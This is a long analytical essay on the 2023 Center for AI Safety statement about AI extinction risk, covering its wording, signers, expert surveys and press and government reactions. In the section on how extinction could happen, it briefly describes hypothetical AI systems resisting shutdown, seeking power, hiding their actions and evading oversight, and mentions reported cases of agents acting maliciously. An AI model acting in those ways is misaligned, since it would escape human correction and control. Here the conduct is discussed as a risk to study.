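The Center for AI Safety introduced pandemics and nuclear war with "such as", so they are examples, and leaving out climate change did not exclude it. Several people who work on the climate signed, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Andrew Revkin of Columbia University's Climate School. Specialists in the two named risks also signed, including Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stephen Luby, an infectious-disease researcher at Stanford.

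Hendrycks used pandemics and nuclear war to argue for acting early. He said in the press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built the bomb. Climate change would have been a weaker example for his argument, since scientists had been warning about it for decades.

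Besides the political worries already described, commenters on the EA Forum gave substantive arguments for and against including climate change. One thought AI was more like biological and nuclear risks because far fewer actors were involved, it was less bound up with daily life, and the harm might arrive suddenly. The point about daily life was truer in 2023 than it is now. The reader who had asked about the omission thought climate change was the best model to follow because it was the one major risk the world was handling well. Another replied that, in the United States at least, climate campaigners had communicated badly. Someone suggested the ozone layer, which governments had successfully protected. But that had taken new rules for a couple of hundred factories that already had substitute chemicals, and the comparison would have made AI risk look easy to manage.

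Another complaint is that nuclear war doesn't belong in the sentence because it would probably not kill everyone. It would most likely come close if smoke from burning cities darkened the sky and ruined harvests for years, and even then people would probably survive somewhere. Signers did not have to deny this, because the sentence applies the word "extinction" only to AI and presents pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks". CAIS did not define that term, but in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave damage to the financial system or to global supply chains as examples of large-scale harm, so a risk can be societal in scale without threatening everyone's life.

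The comparison is lopsided, though, because it sets extinction from AI beside the full range of harms from pandemics and nuclear war, most of which fall well short of extinction. This helps to explain Schneier's mistake. Someone who is sure that nuclear war would leave survivors could still sign the statement, and might even think that "alongside" understates the danger from AI.

### How it would happen

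Ng headed his June 2023 letter "I Don't Get It!" and wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He could see how it might cause bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrations of power. The new fears reminded him of the warnings Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking gave when deep learning took off about ten years earlier, though the new fears were more intense and had prominent scientists behind them. Cristianini made much the same complaint about the missing scenario.

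The statement does not say how AI might cause extinction, which is a practical problem because nobody can reduce a risk without some idea of how it would come about. But several signers had published their ideas about this. Bengio's May post argued that AI would one day match and then surpass human intelligence, that people could build such systems to pursue goals of their own, and that some of those goals might be disastrous. Toasters and calculators are tools, he wrote, but we often give an AI a goal and leave it to work out how to reach it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised his argument around the time of the launch.

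DW listed four ways in which he thought an AI could end up with a dangerous goal:

- A malicious person gives it one. ChatGPT's users had already asked it to plan world domination.
- Its makers describe a harmless goal badly, and it acts on the mistaken version.
- It adopts intermediate goals that help with its task but cost too much, for instance by deciding that it must not let anyone switch it off.
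- Competition among AI systems favours the ones that look after themselves, as evolution does among animals.

Bengio proposed more safety research, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and, for now, a ban on letting AI systems pursue goals in the real world. He also admitted to "a lot of uncertainty and lack of clarity" about how such catastrophes could happen. In his argument, he does not explain why the powerful AI systems that humans would probably have by then would fail to stop a rogue one.

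CAIS put more weight on competition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, used the biologist Richard Lewontin's idea that natural selection operates wherever a population varies, passes its traits on, and contains some variants that spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies try out different versions, build each generation on the last and keep whatever sells. The newsletter gave the example of social media platforms, which probably began by showing posts in order of time, then tested algorithms that kept people scrolling. Feeds became more addictive with each round, although nobody had stated that as a goal. By the same process, CAIS argued, companies under pressure to cut costs will favour systems that replace workers over ones that assist them, and systems that protect themselves and seek power will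 have an advantage. The social media example is persuasive about how competition can produce harm, but addictive feeds are far less serious than extinction, and the newsletter did not explain how people who had lost their power to machines would then lose their lives.

Later in June 2023, Hendrycks and two colleagues at CAIS published a longer overview of catastrophic risks, which sorted them into malicious use, races between developers or states, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. So the complaint that the signers had no mechanism in mind was weaker by the end of June than on 30 May. But none of these accounts traces one chain of events through to extinction, and Bengio and Hendrycks may have thought such a prediction impossible. In the same way, an ordinary chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. The analogy only works for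 people who already accept that the AI would be far more capable than its opponents and working against them, and Ng had not been persuaded of that.

By late 2026 there was more evidence, though still none about the final steps of Bengio's argument. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarised it, found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they were doing, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reported recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resembled the rogue systems people feared. These cases bear on the early steps of the argument. They make it harder to dismiss the idea that a system might do harm nobody had asked for as science fiction, but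 they don't show that a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

The route to extinction through human misuse of AI has also become more concrete, because researchers can now list specific countermeasures. Axios reported that RAND, an American research institute, had set out nine strategies for keeping people from using AI to make biological weapons. Such a weapon would have to kill everyone on Earth to fall under the statement, but a government would also want to prevent far less deadly ones.

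## How the signatures were gathered and how far they represent the field

Because the sentence leaves so much open, its influence came mostly from who signed it. CAIS called the signers "a historic coalition of AI experts", and newspapers reported the statement as a warning from the people who build AI. How much weight the signatures deserve depends on how CAIS found the signers, who was missing, and what randomly sampled AI researchers say.

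### Collecting the names

Roose reported that the organisers first shared the statement with a few well-known AI experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. Hinton had left Google earlier that month and had no employer to consult. A research engineer at Google DeepMind, who did have an employer to consult, was presumably more willing to sign once Hinton had agreed.

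The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. Visitors to its website could also sign through a form, after which CAIS emailed them to check who they were. CAIS warned on the form that there would be a "small delay" before new names appeared. It sought signatures from experts and public figures, so it had far fewer names to check than the organisers of the pause letter did. One early supporter counted this among the statement's advantages.

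The delay annoyed people. Another supporter, commenting on the launch announcement, wrote that CAIS did not seem to have published any new signatures since at least the day before the launch, so well-known people who had agreed to sign were looking for their names and not finding them. The commenter had already heard from someone who thought the signers were impressive but did not trust the organisation. The missing names also made the list less useful for finding collaborators. A worried lecturer is unlikely to work with Hinton, but she might well work with a colleague in her department if she could see that he had signed. The commenter offered to find volunteers to do the checking. CAIS was a very small organisation in May 2023, which probably explains the backlog.

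By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's website displayed nearly 700 names, about twice as many as at the launch, with a button to load more.

The list does not reliably reflect signatories' later job changes or changes of mind. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) still listed Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI and Mira Murati as its chief technology officer, though both had left in 2024. Two co-founders of xAI are listed under that company, which Musk launched in July 2023, so CAIS probably added or updated their entries after the statement came out. Schneier was still on the list in October 2024, sixteen months after he publicly regretted signing. He may never have asked CAIS to remove him.

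### Who signed

CAIS sorts the signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". About 310 of the nearly 700 names listed in October 2024 were in the first group. The sorting is rough. The AI scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta and an adjunct professor of cardiology, while two Turing Award winners are listed among the other notable figures.

The job titles that CAIS printed beside the names allow a more detailed count. These figures come from reading the titles one by one, so they may be off by a few, and a handful of people are counted in two rows.

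| Group | Signers shown in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 64 |
| Other parts of Google | about 22 |
| OpenAI | about 29 |
| Anthropic | about 15 |
| Microsoft | about 7 |
| Professors classed as AI scientists | about 160 |
| Academics at institutions in mainland China | 5 |
| People whose posts concern nuclear weapons or nuclear technology | 7 |
| People whose posts concern epidemics or pandemic preparedness | 4 |
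| Climate scientists and writers | 3 |

Roughly one signer in six worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They included the three chief executives, six of Anthropic's co-founders, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. Many of the others were junior. Some, such as Jan Leike at OpenAI and Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, led AI safety teams and could be expected to sign. Others, such as David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had built their careers on making AI more capable. Critics inferred a commercial motive from the labs' presence, but lab employees were a minority of the signers.

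Professors were the largest group. More than 100 professors of AI had signed by the launch, and the number has grown by about half since then. They include Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig, who also signed. Other signers include Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the standard textbook on deep learning with Aaron Courville.

The press release accurately mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities", but only five academics at Chinese institutions signed. Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan are at Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other two are at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Wuhan University. A research director at SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance also signed, but the list includes no executive from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. The five academics' signatures show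 that concern about extinction was not confined to the West. They are weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general and no evidence about the Chinese government, whose cooperation a "global priority" would need.

The experts on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate got a good deal of attention at the launch, and several had held senior posts. Besides Macfarlane, the former head of the American nuclear regulator, they include Andy Weber, who ran nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief. But they make up only 14 of the names in the table, about 2%. They know a great deal about how governments handle dangerous technologies, so their signatures support the comparison in the second half of the statement, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI could cause extinction.

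The other signatories include several dozen physicists and philosophers, a former prime minister of Nepal, an Apollo astronaut, the musician Grimes and a few journalists. One of the journalists is Brent Goff, chief news anchor of DW, which had listed what the statement left out. Five people from Open Philanthropy, CAIS's largest funder on record, also signed, including its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky.

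### The Turing Award winners

Reports differ on how many Turing Award winners signed, and several of the counts were correct on different dates. The press release listed three: Hinton and Bengio, who won for work on AI, and Martin Hellman, who won for inventing public-key cryptography.

The current list includes two more Turing Award laureates. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), had signed by the launch but became a laureate later, when he shared the 2024 award, announced in March 2025. Joseph Sifakis won in 2007 for work on automatically checking that computer systems behave as their designers intended. The press release's count doesn't include him, so he probably signed after 30 May, though CAIS, which doesn't publish signature dates, may have overlooked him. The list now has five laureates, three of whom won for work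 on AI.

### The reasons signers gave

Most signers gave no public reason, and the form did not ask for one. McKibben, whose 1989 book warned about global warming, explained his signature in an email that Cheddar quoted. He wrote that the world had ignored early warnings about the climate 35 years before, and that it would be smart to think AI through "before it's all a done deal". This is a general reason to take warnings seriously, and McKibben did not claim to have worked out how likely AI was to kill everyone. A person can reasonably sign on those grounds, since the statement doesn't give a likelihood.

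Krueger's reasons were about the technology: he said that AI systems did not need to be self-aware or set their own goals to threaten humanity. Hinton has given his reasons many times and remains at least as worried. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him.

All that can be known about most of the other signers is that they accepted the 22-word statement. Schneier's case shows how little this can mean, and nobody has asked a sample of signers what they thought they were endorsing.

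### Who stayed away

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, was the most conspicuous figure who did not sign. On the day of the launch he wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought it premature to discuss making such a system safe before anybody had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog. He later told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous". The AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) contrasted this remark with the warnings of other prominent AI figures. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the same month that he did not believe AI would take over the world.

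LeCun's argument about timing is serious. Engineers made aircraft safe by building them, finding out why they crashed and changing the design, and nobody could have written useful safety rules for jet engines in 1850. Hendrycks's comparison with the nuclear scientists who spoke up before the bomb existed supports the opposite view. The underlying disagreement between the two men was about whether anybody would be able to learn from the first serious failure. If people could learn from it, LeCun's approach is the normal way to make a technology safe. The signers, or at least those who had thought about it, feared that nobody would be able to.

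CAIS drew attention to Meta's absence by including the line "leaders from Meta have not signed" in the press release's list of notable signers. Mobile World Live, a trade publication, reported this and connected it with Meta's recent message that fears about AI might be overblown. LeCun's views make the absence unsurprising, but Meta's other leaders don't seem to have explained why they didn't sign. Some supporters wondered whether a company policy had stopped employees from signing, or whether CAIS knew fewer people there. A formal ban looks unlikely, because a research scientist at Meta AI and the company's marketing-science director both signed. Meta was not the only large technology company without a senior signer. The names displayed in October 2024 include no executives from Amazon, Apple or Nvidia. The press release didn't mention those companies, presumably because CAIS regarded Meta,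 but not them, as a leading developer of AI models in 2023.

Musk's absence is odder, because he had signed the pause letter and had been warning about AI for years. Neither he nor CAIS seems to have given a reason. Supporters guessed that CAIS had not managed to reach him, that he had not got round to signing, or that nobody had asked him because he was too controversial. The last guess would fit the care CAIS took with the wording. Musk can't have had much against the organisers, since he took on Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser within weeks. One LessWrong commenter also noticed that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was not on the list, but did not know whether anyone had asked him.

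A researcher who isn't on the list may have refused to sign, may never have heard of the statement, or may avoid open letters on principle.

### Why the list can't measure opinion

CAIS has published how many people signed the statement but not how many were asked and declined, so nobody can calculate what share of those asked signed. The list could look the same whether half of all AI researchers agreed with the statement or a twentieth did, provided the text reached enough of the right people.

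Whether the statement reached a researcher seems to have depended on who they knew. Fifteen signers gave their affiliation as the University of Toronto, Hinton's university, and ten of them were classed as AI scientists. Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the largest AI faculties in the world, had three signers, only one of them classed as an AI scientist. Professors' concern about AI probably doesn't differ enough between the two universities to explain this gap. The list also contains runs of philosophers, of physicists and of people from Duke University, perhaps because someone forwarded the text to a department.

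An event at Harvard shows how far self-selection can distort a result. Before a public discussion of existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the average answer as 50.5%. A survey of AI researchers had produced an average of 16.2% and a median (the middle answer when all are ranked) of 5%. Some of the difference comes from the wording and from the two years between the surveys, but much of it must come from who chose to attend. The audience was also more pessimistic than 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field of existential risk, whose median answer to a similar question in February 2026 was 25%.

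CAIS set out only to show that a growing number of experts took the risk seriously. People who cite the list as the view of AI scientists in general need different evidence for that claim.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, signed the statement, so her methods deserve a close look. She has described them in detail.

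AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, five months after the statement. It wrote to everyone it could find who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that researchers worried about risk would not be especially likely to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders.

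In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The third asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome.

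The median answer to the general question was 5%, but the average was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. For the version limited to 100 years, the median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the average as 14.4%, with answers ranging from practically zero to near certainty. Every respondent also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, and the median probability given to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome was again 5%.

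AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The following figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

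The median's doubling from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change. People tend to give probabilities as round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. The 2024 median only just reached 10%, with 51% of answers at or above it. The average, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points. Researchers had probably become somewhat more worried, but much of the increase could come from a different mix of people answering.

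AI researchers were already concerned before the statement. In a 2016 survey, their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, which supports Hendrycks's claim that many people were worried in private. Publicity alone doesn't seem to create common knowledge, though. The paper on the survey was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, yet six years later Krueger and Hendrycks still thought the subject was taboo. A famous scientist's name may reassure nervous colleagues in a way that an anonymous survey result doesn't.

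### Who answered and who did not

The main weakness of the AI Impacts surveys is their low response rate, which was 15% in 2023. The other 85% might think differently, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that they probably do not, or not by much. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so very few quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had a median estimate of 5%, the same as everybody else.

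Grace also looked up who had not responded. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did were more worried than the rest, so a representative sample might have been slightly more pessimistic.

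These checks make a large bias unlikely but don't rule it out. Even if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation believed the risk was zero, about 760 researchers would still have put it at 10% or more, over twice as many as the AI scientists whose names CAIS was showing. So the signers can't be a tiny fringe of the field. But in that worst case, the 760 would be only about 4% of those invited, so any claim about "half of AI researchers" depends heavily on what is assumed about non-respondents.

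The surveys also probably underrepresent staff at frontier labs, because AI Impacts invited published authors and those labs now publish less of their research. CAIS's list has the opposite bias, with lab staff heavily represented among the signers. Neither source gives a good picture of opinion across the field with the labs represented in proportion.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential, since they are more likely to become AI researchers. Optimism about what AI can do may make someone more or less afraid of it, so it isn't obvious whether this makes the respondents more or less worried about extinction.

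### How the wording changes the answers

The estimates are sensitive to how the question is worded. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet in 2023 the median for the narrower question was 10%, twice the median for the general one. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so the difference came from the wording, and partly from the same rounding to 5% or 10%. Describing a specific cause seems to make an outcome easier to imagine and therefore more believable.

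Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events are nearly the same. The extinction figures should not be treated as more exact than these forecasts.

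The surveys also cover more than extinction, the statement's subject. The AI Impacts questions combine "human extinction" with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expects humans to survive as powerless dependants of machines could answer 30% while putting extinction near zero. Headlines reporting that researchers see a "10% chance of extinction" are therefore wrong. The median for extinction alone must be the same or lower, but the surveys don't show how much lower.

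Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a different objection to the framing, that asking researchers for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. The objection has some merit, because a respondent who has never considered the possibility may write 5% to mean "very unlikely" when a number a thousand times smaller would express her view. But AI Impacts allowed people to answer zero, and a survey can hardly find out whether researchers believe in a risk without naming it.

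Other surveys avoid naming existential risk in their questions, and their results look quite different. One study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts points out that this survey had a response rate of 4%, against its own 15%, and described fewer precautions against bias. The two findings could both be true even if the samples were perfect, since a person may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or surveillance. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in the 2024 survey, where 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals.

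A 10% figure can also refer to an event other than extinction. According to NDTV, more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad software failure could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

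### Why experts disagree

Individual researchers' estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed the statement, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others thought the evidence very weak and another group refused to give a number because too little is known.

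In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out where such differences come from by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the main ideas in AI safety and how they reacted to the arguments. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had hardly encountered the arguments they were accepting or rejecting. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned.

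Field took this to mean that explaining the concepts would help. The causation could also run the other way, because worried researchers will read about the subject and those who find it silly have no reason to. AI Impacts found no such gap between the median estimate of respondents who had thought little about the subject and that of everybody else. The two studies measured different things, since a person can think often about smarter-than-human machines without learning the vocabulary of AI safety, and Field's sample was far smaller. His finding is still a problem for anyone who dismisses the risk by pointing to sceptical experts, because some of those experts may never have heard the arguments for taking it seriously.

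AI Impacts' survey questions about what to do are closer to the statement than its questions about probabilities. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research or much more of it, which is probably the best available estimate of how many researchers would broadly agree with the statement. They were almost evenly split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic over the next five years: 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower, though support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in an online Cybernews poll in October 2026 favoured slowing down the most advanced systems. That sample is too small to show that opinion has moved since 2024.

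## How the press, governments and the public responded

The New York Times had a story ready before CAIS published the statement. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* reproduces the opening of an early version, in which a group of industry leaders "is planning to warn" about AI and more than 350 people have signed a sentence CAIS is about to release. Roose must have had the text and a count of the signers in advance. Organisations commonly brief reporters before a launch, and this probably helps explain how such a small non-profit got so much coverage in one day.

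### Industry leaders or scientists

Reporters disagreed about who was giving the warning. The table compares six accounts from 30 May. Five are news stories from outlets mentioned earlier, and the sixth is a short, sceptical piece by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945.

| Account | Who was warning, in the headline or opening | Signers named first | Critics |
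|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | "industry leaders" | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Unnamed sceptics, halfway down |
| Associated Press, as Cheddar ran it | "scientists and tech industry leaders" | Altman and Hinton | Unnamed, halfway down |
| Los Angeles Times | "prominent AI leaders" | Hassabis and Altman | Two named writers, at the end |
| DW | "top AI executives" | Hinton and Bengio | None |
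| Bove, Fortune | "Sam Altman and other technologists" | Altman | Unnamed, towards the end |
| Goudarzi, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | "industry professionals" | Altman, Hassabis and Hinton | Goudarzi herself, then a named linguist |

Only the Associated Press put scientists first in its headline. DW's headline had "executives", but its story began with researchers and named two professors first. According to DW, CAIS's own list opened with Hinton and Bengio, with the heads of the labs after them, so reporters who led with Altman had changed the order.

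Only a minority of the signers were "industry leaders," but focusing on them made a better story. Roose pointed out that the executives were in "the unusual position" of saying that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks. Krueger had been warning of extinction for a decade and had received far less attention, and a list made up entirely of professors would probably have received less too.

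The emphasis on companies also raised the awkward question of why an industry afraid of its own product keeps making it. Goudarzi asked this in the Bulletin, adding that AI was not a natural disaster like a tsunami and that people could put the brakes on it. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* made the same point as a joke, though the first two signers it listed, Hinton and Bengio, were not company executives.

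Five of the six accounts also mentioned Musk in connection with the pause letter. That afternoon the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the statement a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk hadn't signed it.

### Twenty-two words in print

All six accounts included the whole sentence within their first three paragraphs. Nobody could accuse the reporters of quoting selectively, and readers could see for themselves how little the signers had committed to. (Even so, the Times added a comma.)

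The sentence was too long for a headline, so the Times, the Los Angeles Times, DW and Fortune all quoted the same three words from it in theirs, "risk of extinction". The statement's main claim is that mitigating this risk should be a global priority. After "A.I. poses", as in the Times and Fortune headlines, the words read more like a prediction. The headlines were not false, but a signer who thought the odds were low might still have been uncomfortable with them.

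The statement was so short that reporters covering it on 30 May had to look elsewhere for detail, and they chose different material. Roose discussed misinformation, the loss of white-collar jobs and the international agency that Altman and his colleagues had proposed the week before. DW reported Bengio's account of how an AI might acquire a dangerous goal, along with his remedies. The Los Angeles Times took its examples from eight categories of risk that CAIS had described, including AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and humans becoming completely dependent on machines. Someone who read only one of these stories could easily have thought that the signers had endorsed everything in it.

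The Associated Press quoted Hendrycks as saying that nobody was claiming "GPT-4 or ChatGPT today" was causing these concerns, which cleared up the most likely misunderstanding of the statement. The other five accounts don't include this remark or an equivalent one.

News stories quoted critics within hours, though seldom near the top. The web address of the Los Angeles Times story still contains the words "is it a marketing ploy", which suggests that an editor replaced a more suspicious headline with a neutral one. The story ends with two technology writers who raised that suspicion. Goudarzi quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who thought the signers were distracting people from their own harmful practices. By the next day, Salon had published an article about the hostile reactions, *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). Cheryl Rofer, a retired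 nuclear scientist, rejected the statement's comparison. "We have real, existing risks: global warming and nuclear weapons," she wrote. Other career specialists in nuclear weapons had signed the statement.

Nine months after the statement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reprinted it in full, calling it a "chilling one-sentence statement", in an article about whether AI would bring doom or boom. The suspicion that such warnings were marketing also persisted. When Hubinger published his odds of extinction in September 2026, many people treated his post as either a communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His employer, Anthropic, was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios disagreed with both readings and pointed out that Hinton and others had been giving similar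 figures for years.

### The White House

The laughter that Krueger complained about came on 30 March 2023, after Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this did not sound good. She laughed, answered, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something," and thanked him for the drama before moving on.

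On 30 May Jean-Pierre got a similar question, apparently from Doocy again, since she called the reporter Peter. He said a group of experts had ranked the extinction risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked if President Biden agreed. According to Rev's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023), she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that "we must first mitigate its risk" to seize its opportunities. She also said the president and vice president had told company heads to make sure their products were safe before release, but she did not say whether Biden agreed with the experts.

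Jean-Pierre was repeating an existing White House line when she said "mitigate", not echoing the statement. The White House had used almost the same sentence when it announced its AI measures on 4 May.

At a White House briefing the next day, a reporter asked John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril, that the president wanted government and companies to work together on both, and that "we're taking this extremely seriously". By "this" he seems to have meant AI in general. On 1 June, President Biden warned that AI could "overtake human thinking".

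Jean-Pierre's tone had changed since March, but the substance of her answer had changed much less. She had told Doocy in March, too, that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", and had referred him to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on issues such as privacy and discrimination. Doocy's question had also changed. In March he read out, somewhat theatrically, one man's view that everyone would almost certainly die, and she was laughing at least partly at his delivery. In May he could cite hundreds of experts who had said something milder, which was harder to laugh at in public. This was roughly the effect CAIS had hoped for, but other events that May, from Hinton's resignation to Altman's testimony, would also have made the question sound less absurd.

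### Sunak and von der Leyen

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave the statement more attention than any other head of government on record. He shared it on Twitter, writing, "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he accepted there were concerns about an "existential risk" but insisted AI could bring "massive benefits to the economy and society".

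Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, published in the New Statesman on 31 May, opened with "We could all die" and then printed the statement in full. He described Sunak's government as "keenly light touch" and said it had promised a "pro-innovation" approach two months earlier.

Sunak's government was already willing to talk about existential threats from AI six days before CAIS published its statement. On 24 May he met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom would sign the CAIS statement. The UK government published their joint statement with him about the meeting as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). That evening Panickssery (2023) posted the joint statement on the EA Forum under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*.

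In June Sunak opened the London Tech Week conference alongside Hassabis, who had signed the statement and was an adviser to the government. Someone asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he started with jobs and misuse, then moved to systems with abilities that their makers had not foreseen. He said this led to risks that "some would call existential" and others would place "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war". He used the statement's comparison, and even its word "alongside", but he attributed the view to other people and didn't say whether he shared it.

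Sunak quoted the whole sentence on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and credited it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". At the start of his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. According to the text copied to the EA Forum as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, before quoting the sentence he said the government was taking the unusual step of publishing its analysis of the dangers, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that criminals could use it for fraud and cyberattacks, and that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely.

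*Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* (Cooke, 2023), a story for the broadcaster GB News, left out much of this caution. It presented words that the prime minister had quoted from experts as his own. Anyone who read only the opening would have thought that Sunak himself had said tackling the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

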